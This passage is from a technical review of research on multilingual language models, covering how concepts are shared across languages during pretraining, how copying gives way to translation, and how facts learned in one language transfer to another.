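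The manual check also showed that some of the gain from patching did not reflect a better ability to translate. The French word *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without a patch, the model sometimes translated it as the fruit. With one, it wrote *attorney*, because the other languages in the average have different words for the two meanings, which removes the ambiguity. The model also copied the French *tour* unchanged into English, but wrote *tower* when patched. In both cases, it may have been able to translate the word correctly without the patch.

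The automatic scoring also counts some good answers as wrong. For instance, the test data lists *wife* as the translation of *femme*, although *woman* is just as correct. Differences between the settings are therefore more informative than the accuracy level itself.

### Are the two studies looking at the same period?

The timing of the checkpoints could explain most of the disagreement. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the 560-million-parameter version trained on batches of 256 sequences. At 2,048 tokens per sequence, 1,000 steps come to about half a billion tokens, so the models can be compared by the number of tokens they had trained on.

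| Tokens seen | Model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | BLOOM-560M | language easy to identify at every layer, experts weakly aligned |
| 5 billion | BLOOM-560M | Spanish experts produce mainly Spanish |
| 10 billion | LMU model | first sign of shared mechanisms in the middle layers |
| 48 billion | EuroLLM-1.7B | first checkpoint |
| 52 billion | BLOOM-560M | Spanish experts produce mainly English |
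| 210 billion | Apertus 8B | first checkpoint, patching already works |

In BLOOM-560M, the alignment of experts rose clearly between steps 1,000 and 100,000 and hardly changed afterward, so the merging was largely over by step 100,000. EuroLLM's first checkpoint comes at almost the same point in training. If EuroLLM also went through a stage with separate concepts, that stage could have ended before the first checkpoint. The layer-swapping evidence that Körner, Matveev and colleagues report from the LMU model would also fit this timeline.

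However, token counts are only a rough guide to how far a model has developed. The LMU model could repeat a given word 94 percent of the time after 9.5 billion tokens, whereas EuroLLM did so consistently only from its second checkpoint. Many of EuroLLM's patched outputs at the first two checkpoints were gibberish or obviously unrelated to the target. EuroLLM may have been less developed at 48 billion tokens than the table implies. If so, its checkpoints cover more of the relevant period.

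Körner and colleagues repeated the test on two other models, with English as the only output language. The Apertus results don't show whether concepts start out separate, because patching already worked at the first checkpoint and improved little after that. OLMo-2 7B has a checkpoint at just 1 billion tokens. In that model, English copying generally worked better than the mixed patches, which improved over training, and the gap was clearest at the beginning. That looks more like separate concepts that merge later, but OLMo-2 learned almost entirely from English text, so English would have come first in any case.

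The measures also differ. Expert neurons show whether two languages use the same individual neurons, while patching shows whether a whole hidden state from one language works in another. Patching could work even if most of the expert neurons are specific to one language, as long as the part of the hidden state that carries the meaning is compatible. Patching also requires a model that can already translate. If it had failed in BLOOM at 5 billion tokens, the concepts might have been separate, or the model might just not have learned to translate yet.

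Similar hidden states don't guarantee that a model can use one language's representations in another. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for extracting features that look more alike across languages. The researchers swapped the values of these features between languages while models solved mathematics problems. Greater similarity made the features more interchangeable in Qwen but not in Gemma, and gave mixed results in Llama and Phi. Shared representations also need not be neutral between languages, since Mukherjee and colleagues found that a second language changes where English concepts lie.

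BLOOM may have shared some concepts across languages earlier than the compression account implies. In the 1.1-billion-parameter version, Bayazit and colleagues found a feature for "boss" that responded to the word in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi and already had an effect after 6 billion tokens of training. But their crosscoder pools several checkpoints, so the feature might have responded to the word in fewer languages at that point.

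The evidence is compatible with a short period in which concepts are mostly separate in each language, lasting for the first few tens of billions of training tokens, at least in BLOOM-560M, followed by a long period of refinement. It doesn't establish that every multilingual model starts with separate concepts. The obvious next step is to run the steering and patching tests on one model with closely spaced early checkpoints, such as the LMU model.

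### Does limited capacity cause the merging?

Even if concepts start out separate, they might merge for reasons other than a shortage of parameters. In the most direct test of whether such a shortage matters, Dufter and Schütze (2020, *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*) trained small masked language models on English and "Fake-English", a copy of English in which every token has a new ID number. The two languages therefore have the same grammar but share no tokens. The score below averages how often a model correctly matches sentences and words with their counterparts in the other language, with 1 being perfect. Some models also had separate position vectors for each language, which tell the model where each token is in the sentence.

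| Model | Common position vectors | Separate position vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Small (64 numbers per hidden state) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Large (768 numbers per hidden state) | 0.58 | 0.01 |

The model aligned the languages less when it was larger, and hardly at all when it had separate position vectors, as the compression account predicts. But the training text had only 228,000 words per language, and the large model had nearly memorized it, with a training perplexity of 2 compared with 9 for the small one. The large model also used a different learning rate. Models that train on hundreds of billions of tokens can't memorize most of their data, so the result may not apply to them.

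In the BLOOM family, the effect of size goes the other way. Zeng and colleagues found that the meaning score rose and the language score fell as model size increased from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. According to Wang and colleagues, BLOOM models of different sizes were trained on about the same number of tokens, so the larger models shared more between languages despite having more capacity for the same amount of data. Under a simple version of the compression account, they should have shared less. Supporters of that account could reply that even the largest of these models is short of capacity and that larger models find efficient solutions sooner. Zeng and colleagues call the reasons for their patterns speculative.

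Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared successive releases of 20 open models. Among models of similar size, such as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, later releases had a higher ratio of neurons that mattered in all six tested languages to neurons that mattered in only some. More sharing at a constant size would be consistent with compression, but the releases also differ in data and training methods, and they are not checkpoints of one training run.

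It is also unclear how scarce capacity is. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that, under two conditions for an ideal multilingual space, the capacity required grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. If it were exactly proportional to the logarithm, going from 10 to 100 languages would only double the requirement. The proof concerns what a space could hold in principle, and the paper still reports that quality dropped in practice as languages were added.

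The most serious rival explanation comes from models that never had to share anything. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared small models that had each been trained on a single language, with separate weights, tokens and texts. They looked for the rotation *W* that best maps one model's sentence vectors *X* onto the vectors *Y* that another model gives their translations:

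$$W^* = \underset{W^\top W = I}{\arg\min}\ \lVert XW - Y\rVert_F^2$$

The condition under "arg min" permits only rotations and reflections, which leave all distances and angles within *X* unchanged. The nearest vector was the correct translation in 0.2 percent of cases before the rotation and 88.7 percent afterward, averaged over 36 language pairs. The similarity between untransformed models, measured with CKA, also grew with the amount of training data.

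The rotated vectors also worked inside the German model. Zhou and colleagues took the English model's hidden state for one country, rotated it and inserted it into the German model as it processed a prompt about another country's capital. This made the first country's capital more likely in 85 percent of cases, compared with 98 percent for a hidden state from the German model itself and about 50 percent for random vectors. Making an answer more likely is easier than making it the model's first choice, and the researchers chose the layer at which patching began based on the results. Even so, the two models arranged concepts similarly without any pressure to save space by sharing them across languages, presumably because different languages describe much the same world.

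The separate models lacked a common orientation. Without the rotation, the English hidden states pushed the German model toward the right capital less often than chance. A jointly trained model also has to bring its languages into the same orientation, and compression could still help it do so. But shared weights or tokens might be enough, even in a model with spare capacity.

To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary model capacity while keeping the languages, the data and their order the same. If compression causes the merging, concepts should merge later, or less completely, in wider models, and earlier when more languages share the same weights. Because larger models learn faster, researchers should compare checkpoints with equal loss. Following individual neurons through the transition would also help. If some of the Spanish and English earthquake neurons come to serve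 both languages and the rest become free for other uses, that would suggest compression. If new shared neurons appear while the language-specific ones remain, the model has gained a shared concept without freeing any capacity.

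## How does a model learn to translate words it was never taught to translate?

A model that shares a concept between two languages may still be unable to translate it, because it also has to produce the word in the requested language. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner and colleagues tracked the LMU model's ability to translate words through its 200 checkpoints. The model trained for 281 hours on web text in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Indonesian, Chinese and Japanese, with no translation exercises. It learned to copy words from the prompt before it learned to translate them.

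### A test with 7,200 questions

Each question gives the model a few example translations and then a new word to translate. The researchers tested 100 concepts and took the examples from another 25. The nine languages form 72 source-target pairs, for a total of 7,200 questions. To collect acceptable answers, the researchers combined the output of five machine translation systems with dictionary entries, used a Claude model to filter out bad candidates, and checked the rest by hand. They expect that some valid translations are still missing, which would make the scores slightly too low.

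Suppose the examples include *Hund* → *chien* ("dog"), and the model then has to translate *Haus* ("house") into French. The correct answer is *maison*. If the model writes *chien*, it has copied from the examples, which the researchers call context copying. If it writes *Haus*, it has copied the source word.

Copying the source word is occasionally correct, as with *ala*, which means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian. Such words account for 4.4 percent of the questions. In another 18.5 percent, the source word shares some tokens with a correct translation. In the remaining 77.1 percent, they share no tokens.

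### Copying comes first

By about 9.5 billion tokens, the model had learned basic grammar and could repeat a given word. The grammar tests were deliberately easy. For the six European languages, they covered only subject-verb agreement. For Chinese and Japanese, the researchers kept only sentence types on which other models had scored at least 85 percent, and they found no suitable test for Indonesian. Harder grammar may take much longer to learn.

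In the first phase of training, the model had not yet learned to translate, and copying reached 56.3 percent of its outputs on the translation test. At first, it often copied answers from the examples in the prompt. Later in the phase, it did this less and increasingly copied the word it was asked to translate. That word is still usually the wrong answer, but copying it shows that the model had begun to pick out the relevant word in the prompt.

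Copying probably develops early because it is so useful for predicting ordinary text, where names and phrases recur. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found that 31.7 percent of tokens in its training data completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same stretch of text. A model can predict many of these tokens by finding the earlier pair and copying its second token.

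### Translation from 11 billion tokens

The second phase began soon afterward, at about 11 billion tokens, when the model first translated words that share no tokens with their translations, which it could not have done by copying. By the end of training, it answered 32.1 percent of all questions correctly. EuroLLM-1.7B, which is about the same size but was trained on roughly a hundred times as much text, scored 61.1 percent on the same test.

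Words whose correct translation is a copy contribute little to the final score. The LMU model got about 90 percent of these words right, which adds roughly 4 percentage points. The other 28 points come from words it had to change. Accuracy on the copyable words dipped slightly early in the second phase, when the model began to suppress copying even where it was correct.

The model translated 57.8 percent of the word pairs correctly at one or more checkpoints, but often got them wrong again later. The first checkpoint where the model gets a word right is therefore a noisy measure of when it learned that word.

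Translation into English was much more accurate than translation from English, and this gap appeared around the start of the second phase. The researchers attribute it to the large share of English in the training data. Translation into Chinese and Japanese was also somewhat better than translation from them, possibly because their scripts make it easier for the model to stay in the right language.

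Token overlap helped on average, but it could also mislead the model. For example, the German word *irrtümlich* ("mistaken") led the model to the French word *irréparable* ("irreparable"), which starts with the same letters. Partial overlap also made the model more likely to copy the source word by mistake. At the end of training, such copies still made up about half of the errors between Spanish and Portuguese, in both directions. This experiment can't separate the effect of token overlap from that of language similarity, but controlled studies of token overlap can.

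### Could the model have learned from translations on the web?

To estimate how many translations the training data contained by chance, the researchers used a separate model to find sentences in different languages with very similar meanings. The average rate of such sentences ranged from 0.24 percent for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61 percent for English and Spanish. The rates stayed about constant during training, so a sudden increase in translations can't explain why the second phase began when it did. But the total number the model had seen kept growing, and even a low rate can add up over 37 billion tokens.

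Word frequency explains little about when the model first translates a word correctly. The researchers counted how often the model had seen the source word, the target word, and both within 150 characters of each other. Together, these counts explained 8.7 percent of the variation in timing. The researchers suspect that the accidental parallel sentences matter more, but testing this would require training another model without them.

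### Following the competition through the layers

To see where translation overtakes copying, Körner and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer. They compared the score of a correct translation with that of the source word. Because words can have several tokens, they averaged the log probability over the tokens of each candidate *w*. The margin at layer ℓ is then

$$m_\ell = s_\ell(\text{translation}) - s_\ell(\text{source word}), \qquad s_\ell(w) = \frac{1}{|w|}\sum_{i=1}^{|w|}\log p_\ell(w_i \mid \text{prompt}, w_{<i})$$

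where |*w*| is the number of tokens and $w_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before token *i*. If the translation scores −2 and the source word −1, the margin is −1 and the layer favors copying.

In the lower and middle layers, words for the same concept in all nine languages had similar scores. From about layer 15 (counting from 0), the source word scored higher than the others, and later in training so did the correct translation. The source word scored highest at first, but during the second phase the translation's score in the last layers kept rising until it overtook the source word's, which fell in the final layer.

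This matches the change in the model's answers, but the margin doesn't show which parameters cause it. The comparison is also imperfect because the logit lens favors some scripts over others, and averaging over tokens doesn't fully remove the effect of word length.

### Tracing a change in loss to parameters and data

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, developed a method of that name for attributing a model's behavior to its parameters, training data and training steps. It starts from the change in loss on a chosen example during one training step *s*:

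$$\Delta L_s = \sum_i \bar g_{s,i}\,\Delta\theta_{s,i}$$

Here $\Delta\theta_{s,i}$ is the change in parameter *i*, and $\bar g_{s,i}$ is the average slope of the loss with respect to that parameter between the old weights and the new ones. If a parameter falls by 0.001 and the slope averages 2, the parameter contributes −0.002 to the change in loss. The training algorithm determines how much each piece of training text contributed to $\Delta\theta_{s,i}$, so the method can also divide the change in loss among the texts.

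To study copying, the LMU researchers chose words that the model mostly failed to translate. They computed the loss once with the correct translation as the target and once with the source word. A parameter change promotes copying if it mainly lowers the loss for the source word. They also wrote simple sentences containing the test concepts, machine-translated them, and calculated how adding this parallel text to a real training batch would affect copying, without training the model on it.

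In the first phase, the value matrices in the attention blocks of layers 0, 1 and 2 contributed most to copying. (An attention block uses queries and keys to select which positions to draw on, and values to determine what it takes from them.) In the second phase, the parameters that did most to reduce copying were in layers 6 to 9.

The contributions added up to the real change in loss with an average error below 1 percent. However, the main analysis covered only one in every 500 training steps and a fifth of the training data at those steps. A high score also doesn't show what changing the parameter would do. The attribution to data has even less support. In tests on small image models, Eichin and colleagues found that ExPLAIND predicted the effects of training examples about as well as an older method, TracIn, and slightly worse than another, TRAK.

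Eichin and colleagues also applied the method to EuroLLM and found two phases, but these are probably different from the LMU model's. In EuroLLM, the feed-forward blocks contributed most of the early progress, and attention became more important after about step 60,000. At EuroLLM's batch size, that is about 755 billion tokens, roughly 20 times as many as in the whole LMU run.

### Turning copying up and down

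The LMU researchers tested the parameters directly by multiplying them by 2 or 0.5 and running the translation test again.

| Parameters | Multiplied by 2 | Multiplied by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention values, layers 0–2 | both kinds of copying almost triple | exact copies fall from 2,203 to 964 |
| Six parameter groups, layers 6–9 | context copying triples, source copying doubles | context copying quadruples, source copying does not rise in the same way |

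The table gives the results for the final checkpoint. Doubling the value matrix in an attention block doubles what the block adds to the hidden state without changing which positions it draws on. The results for layers 0 to 2 are therefore good evidence that these layers help determine how strongly the model copies. Halving the values lowered translation accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, mainly on words that the model could translate correctly by copying. That fits the estimate that correct copies account for about 4 points of accuracy.

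Layers 6 to 9 are harder to interpret, because copying increased in both cases. Körner and colleagues conclude that these layers control both whether to copy and where to copy from. The attention calculation supports the second claim. In layer 9, the researchers scaled both the queries and the keys, so halving them divides the attention scores by four and spreads attention over more positions. The model might then copy words from the examples instead of the source word. But almost any damage to these layers could disrupt a finely balanced choice between copying and translating. Scaling random parameters in the same layers would help to rule this out.

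### Combining layers from different checkpoints

Layer swapping combines layers from different points in training. The researchers divided the network into bottom layers (0 to 9), middle layers (10 to 15) and top layers (16 to 23). They combined the bottom and top layers from the final checkpoint with the middle layers from an earlier one, then ran the translation test on the resulting network without further training.

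When its middle layers came from the checkpoint at 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, the combined model answered about 29 percent of the questions correctly, which is 90 percent of the final accuracy. With middle layers from the checkpoint at 25 billion tokens, it reached 98 percent of the final accuracy. For checkpoints after 10 billion tokens, the combined models outperformed the original checkpoints by up to 30 percent of the final accuracy. The researchers conclude that the middle layers' general mechanisms for translation were largely in place by 18.8 billion tokens, and that later gains came from the outer layers.

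All the combined models have the same outer layers, so only the middle layers can explain why accuracy rises when those layers come from later checkpoints. Once accuracy levels off, further changes to the middle layers don't help. The original model at 18.8 billion tokens translated less well than its middle layers allowed because its outer layers were not yet good enough at using them.

However, the original checkpoint could already translate many words. If the combined model reached 90 percent of the final accuracy and the gain was at most 30 percent of it, the original checkpoint must have reached at least 60 percent, which means it answered at least about 19 percent of the questions correctly.

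The result also doesn't show that the middle layers contribute most to the translation. In the combined model, 18 of the 24 layers come from the end of training, and each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so information from the well-trained bottom layers can reach the top even if the middle contributes little. The rise in accuracy shows that the middle matters, but part of the rise could come from the middle becoming more compatible with the final outer layers. If so, earlier middle layers may have been more capable than the test suggests, which would make 18.8 billion tokens too late an estimate.

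In the first half of training, however, combining the final bottom and middle layers with an earlier checkpoint's top layers improved accuracy about as much as combining the final bottom and top layers with its middle layers. By the same reasoning, the top layers were then about as ready as the middle ones. The final bottom and middle layers together also removed the peak in copying errors, while the final bottom and top layers increased copying. This suggests that the bottom and middle layers have to work together to suppress wrong copies.

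The final checkpoint may also have an advantage unrelated to translation mechanisms, because the learning rate fell during the last tenth of training, which slightly lowered the loss. Some of the gain from the final layers may come from this.

Eichin and colleagues studied a small model that learned addition modulo 113, and there too, putting the final model's outer layers into earlier checkpoints improved them. They also put the final model's attention layer and first feed-forward layer into an otherwise randomly initialized model and trained it. This model learned to solve new problems within 200 steps, without the usual initial period of memorization. A similar experiment with the LMU model's middle layers would test more directly whether they contain a reusable translation mechanism.

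### How far the timetable applies

The LMU model was still improving when its training ended, so the researchers limit their conclusions to early training. They tested single words in prompts with examples, so their results do not show how models learn to translate words in context. The examples made context copying possible, and a prompt without them would produce different errors. The division into three blocks is partly a matter of choice, since the bottom and middle layers developed at the same time. The researchers also did not directly compare hidden states between languages, which concept patching on EuroLLM does.

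The exact timing could differ in another run of the same model. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared ten Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size, which differed in their random starting weights, learned the same task at different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. Larger models learned earlier on average and more reliably, but the LMU model's figures of 11 billion and 18.8 billion tokens come from a single run.

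The same study includes a more precise version of layer swapping. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could solve a task and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. Doing this for 16 heads was enough to recover most of the improvement. Because the two checkpoints are neighbors, their layers are more likely to be compatible. However, the researchers chose those 16 heads because they had the largest effect on the task.

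### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy concepts

Studies of attention heads suggest how one network can both copy and translate. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains *waxwing*, split into the tokens *w*, *ax* and *wing*. When *w* appears again, the head finds the earlier *w* and makes *ax* more likely as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a head that copies random tokens this way and also helps translate between English, French and German.

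In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models mostly use different attention heads to copy whole words and to copy individual tokens. To identify heads that copy whole words, they gave a model a sequence of random tokens followed by *waxwing*, then the same random tokens followed by *w*. In a second run, they replaced the first half of the prompt with other random tokens, so that *waxwing* no longer appeared. They then copied one head's output from the first run into the second, at the token just before the final *w*. If this raised the probability of *ax*, two tokens after that position, the head was probably carrying the whole word. To identify token induction heads, they instead measured the effect on the next token in a random sequence.

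Removing the concept induction heads from Llama-2-7B harmed translation but not word-for-word copying. Removing the token induction heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, but it could still translate, and it sometimes paraphrased sentences it was asked to repeat. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

The concept heads' output also worked across languages. When Feucht and colleagues copied the output of 80 of these heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt about "child" into a Japanese–Chinese prompt about another word, the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". Copying the output of a different set of heads changed the output language without changing the meaning. *Translation Heads* (2026) likewise distinguishes heads that identify the output language from heads that translate.

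There is only mixed evidence that the LMU model's two phases correspond to these two kinds of induction heads. In OLMo-2-7B, some concept heads copied single tokens earlier in training, though this was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. But the LMU researchers changed layers and groups of parameters, not individual heads. The locations also don't match neatly, since Feucht and colleagues often found token induction heads in late layers, whereas the LMU model's strongest copying parameters were in the first three. This may be because those early layers record at each position which token came before it, information that induction heads require.

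### Does a model have to copy before it can translate?

Şahin and colleagues tested whether copying is a necessary step. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters normally and another in which tokens that complete a repeated pair did not count toward the loss. This removed much of the incentive to copy. A stricter version also excluded repetitions of similar tokens. At the end of training, the models had the following accuracy in repeating random tokens and in translating single words from eight languages into English:

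| Training | Repetition compared with normal model | Translation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | 4.3% |
| Exact repetitions excluded | 66% lower | 6.1% |
| Similar repetitions also excluded | 89% lower | 7.9% |

Translation and concept induction heads still developed despite much weaker copying, so a model probably doesn't have to become good at copying before it can translate. Strong copying might even hinder translation, although the differences in translation were statistically significant for only four of the eight languages in the first comparison and five in the second.

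The experiment can show only a limited amount about translation because even the best model translated just 14.5 percent of French words and 1 percent of Indonesian ones. The main results also come from one run of each version. Excluding repetitions weakened copying but didn't eliminate it, so a small amount of copying could still be necessary. Training the LMU model again with the same exclusions would show whether its second phase begins at the same point when the first phase is much weaker.

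## How does a fact learned in one language become available in another?

Suppose a model is asked in Persian where Albert Einstein died and correctly answers Princeton. It may have learned this from Persian text, or learned it from English text and transferred it to Persian. It may also have guessed from surface cues, for instance by choosing a place that often appears near the names of physicists. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these three routes. A correct answer alone doesn't show which one the model took.

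Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, made an early attempt to separate direct learning from transfer. They studied mBERT, a masked language model trained on Wikipedia in 103 languages, and searched Wikipedia for the facts that it got right in each language. They treated facts missing from that language's training text as candidates for transfer, but concluded that the model had transferred only a fraction of them.

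Raw scores for factual recall are hard to compare between languages. mBERT got 12 percent of facts right in Afrikaans and only 1.3 percent in Japanese, although Japanese has far more training text. Much of the gap came from the tokenizer, which splits most Japanese answers into several tokens. For single-token answers, mBERT scored 17 percent in Afrikaans and 15 percent in Japanese.

### How often the model has seen a fact

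*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of OLMo-7B. The researchers tested checkpoints every 1,000 steps up to step 50,000, then every 5,000 up to step 400,000 (about 1.7 trillion tokens). To estimate how often the model had seen a fact, they counted the training documents that contained both its subject and its answer, such as *France* and *Paris*.

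Accuracy in English reached about 80 percent by step 50,000 and hardly improved afterward. Accuracy in Arabic, Japanese and Korean leveled off much earlier and much lower, with Arabic ending at about 18 percent. Script seemed to matter more than language family. Accuracy leveled off early in Greek, which is related to English but has its own alphabet, and kept improving in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses Latin letters.

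At step 400,000, the logarithm of a fact's frequency had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it. This relationship was weak at step 10,000 but strong by step 30,000. It describes averages over many facts and is less informative about individual ones. For each language, Liu and colleagues also looked for the number of documents that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. The table shows some of their results, excluding facts whose names are spelled the same in another of the 12 languages. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome, regardless of a fact's frequency.

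| Language | Threshold (documents) | Recalled facts above it | Recalled facts below it | Accuracy using threshold | Accuracy ignoring frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 740 | 7 | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| Spanish | 5 | 391 | 106 | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| French | 19 | 436 | 134 | 62.4% | 60.4% |
| Turkish | 3,068 | 27 | 369 | 63.6% | 62.5% |
| Russian | 201 | 17 | 319 | 70.2% | 69.0% |
| Greek | 483 | 4 | 190 | 83.5% | 83.4% |
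| Arabic | 3,485 | 1 | 209 | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The threshold hardly helps predict which facts the model will get right. In Arabic, it predicts that the model will get almost everything wrong, and 209 of the 210 facts that the model got right fall below it. The model is still more likely to recall frequent facts. In Russian, for example, it recalled nearly all facts that appeared in more than 1,000 documents, but there were few of them.

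Liu and colleagues attribute most of the correct answers below the threshold to transfer from English, where the same facts are usually common. Many of these answers concern continents and religions, and in languages with non-Latin scripts, some also concern musical instruments and manufacturers. Languages in Latin script benefit across more kinds of fact, such as citizenship, perhaps because the names of countries look alike (Bulgaria is *Bulgària* in Catalan and *Bulgaristan* in Turkish). The hidden states for the facts attributed to transfer were also closer to their English counterparts than those for rare facts that the model got wrong, and the gap was clear from about step 50,000.

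This evidence for transfer is suggestive at best. Continents and religions are also the easiest facts to guess, because they have few possible answers. The two groups of rare facts contain different kinds of relation, which could affect similarity by itself. The definition of "rare" is loose, since an Arabic fact could appear in 3,000 documents and still qualify. To separate transfer from the other two routes, researchers have to control the model's training data.

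### One stored fact or two?

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied how facts transfer between languages by training small models from scratch on facts about invented people, written in two invented languages. Most of the models had about 2 million parameters and six layers. The facts were the city and year of each person's birth and death. Each language was a set of sentence templates made of random tokens, and the two languages shared only names, cities and years. The researchers presented some facts in both languages and the rest in only one, varying the share presented in both from 0 to 30 percent.

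One of the invented people is Luke Dunn, who was born in Edmonton. For readability, this example calls the two languages English and Spanish. If his birthplace appears only in Spanish, as *Luke Dunn nació en Edmonton*, the test is whether the model can complete *Luke Dunn was born in*. When the researchers tested facts in the language of training, using held-out templates, every model was more than 99 percent accurate. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent.

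A simplified calculation shows what makes the difference. Let *f* be the part of the hidden state before the answer that represents Luke Dunn's birthplace, and *l* a part that represents the language. Both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The hidden states for the two prompts are

$$h_{\text{es}} = f + b\,l, \qquad h_{\text{en}} = f - b\,l$$

where *b* is the strength of the language part. The model scores *Edmonton* by the dot product of the hidden state with a list of weights, *w*. A training step on the Spanish sentence moves *w* in the direction of $h_{\text{es}}$, which raises the Spanish score in proportion to $h_{\text{es}} \cdot h_{\text{es}} = 1 + b^2$ and the English score in proportion to $h_{\text{es}} \cdot h_{\text{en}} = 1 - b^2$. The English prompt therefore gets the fraction

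$$\frac{1-b^2}{1+b^2}$$

of the benefit. If *b* is 0.2, the fraction is 92 percent, so the model in effect stores the fact once for both languages. If *b* is 1, the fraction is zero, and the model has to learn Luke Dunn's birthplace again from English text. A real network adjusts many layers at once, but there too, similar hidden states allow training in one language to affect the other.

The fraction is also the cosine between the two hidden states, which is why similarity can reveal how a model stores facts. Blum and colleagues defined a unification score as

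$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{sim}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{sim}(X,X)}\right]$$

where *X* and *Y* are the hidden states for the same fact in the two languages, and sim is their average cosine. The denominator compares different sentences in the same language. Across training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. Part of this may simply reflect the share of parallel facts, which was also closely related to accuracy. The score is misleading at the very start of training, when it is about 1 because the model doesn't yet distinguish the languages. To select checkpoints, the researchers therefore multiplied it by accuracy within a language.

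They also compared the hidden states of two models at successive checkpoints. One model had 8 percent parallel facts and transferred poorly, while the other had 30 percent and eventually transferred perfectly. Around checkpoint 564, similarity between the first model's hidden states depended mainly on language, so sentences in the same language had similar hidden states even when they stated different facts. At the end of training, the hidden states for people born in Bern still formed a separate group for each language in the first model, but a single group in the second.

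In these models, early separation between languages tended to go with poor transfer, whereas in the compression account of word meaning, concepts that start separate later merge. Transfer did not improve when the models were trained for ten times as long, given ten times as many facts or made larger. A model can still share some kinds of facts more fully than others, since one transferred years perfectly but cities only partly.

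### What pushes the languages apart

Blum and colleagues identify two causes of separate storage. One is that the language helps to predict the answer. Suppose there are only two cities, and Edmonton is the answer in 80 percent of Spanish sentences but only 20 percent of English ones. A model that doesn't yet know any individual facts has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, if it ignores the language. If it takes the language into account, its loss is

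$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.50$$

Distinguishing the languages therefore helps the model before it has learned about anyone in particular. This benefit would disappear if both cities were equally common in both languages. To test this, the researchers added the same new facts to a dataset in two ways. In one version, they placed the facts so that every answer became equally common in both languages. In the other, they put each fact in the language where its answer was already more common. Transfer was consistently worse in the second version. Balancing the answers improved transfer even when no fact appeared in both languages.

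The other cause is that the language is easy to recognize. When tokens are whole words, almost any token identifies the language. An experiment compared two models that used single characters as tokens instead, one with both languages in lowercase and the other with one language in capitals. The all-lowercase model transferred better at every share of parallel facts.

These experiments change the training data directly, so they are much better evidence of causes than the OLMo correlations. But the languages have no grammar or vocabulary of their own beyond the templates, and names like *Luke Dunn* and *Edmonton* are spelled the same in both languages, so the model never has to connect a name with its equivalent in another script, as it would for English and Persian.

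### Taking the facts out of the Persian text

Oji and colleagues tested transfer between two real languages, English and Persian. They started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on 187 billion tokens, mostly English text and some code. They then continued pretraining it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in to limit forgetting. They used several versions of the Persian text, which varied in how much information they left out about the test facts. These facts covered 437 people, places and other subjects.

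For each of 500 facts, the model had to give the true sentence a higher probability than four false ones. The hard version used plausible wrong answers. For an Iranian writer's birthplace, these might be other large Iranian cities, so that the model couldn't find the answer from a Persian-sounding name alone. The easier version drew wrong answers at random from the same kind of fact. Random guessing would score 20 percent in both.

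| Training | Persian accuracy, hard answers | Persian accuracy, random answers |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Plus all Persian text | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Plus Persian, without sentences that name both subject and answer | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Plus Persian, without any sentence that names the subject | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Plus Persian, without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.4% |

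Removing only the sentences that named both subject and answer left a lot of information behind, because documents often spread a fact over several sentences. The model could apparently still learn the fact from the sentences that remained. Removing every sentence about the subject had a much larger effect. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text did no harm, so the loss of text itself did not explain the difference.

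On the hard test, the full Persian text improved accuracy by 20.6 percentage points over the English-only model. Removing the subjects from that text reduced the improvement to 6.4 points. This is an upper limit on the contribution of transfer, because a model that has learned Persian may also be better at guessing in Persian. The limit is approximate, because with 500 questions each score has a standard error of about 2 points. A model trained only on Persian text without the subjects would provide a better baseline, but Oji and colleagues didn't train one.

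Other evidence also suggests that some transfer took place. After training without the subjects, the model got 39.9 percent of the facts it knew in English right in Persian, compared with 24.4 percent of those it didn't know. For the English-only model, the figures were 27.5 and 24.1 percent, so the gap isn't just due to some facts being easier than others.

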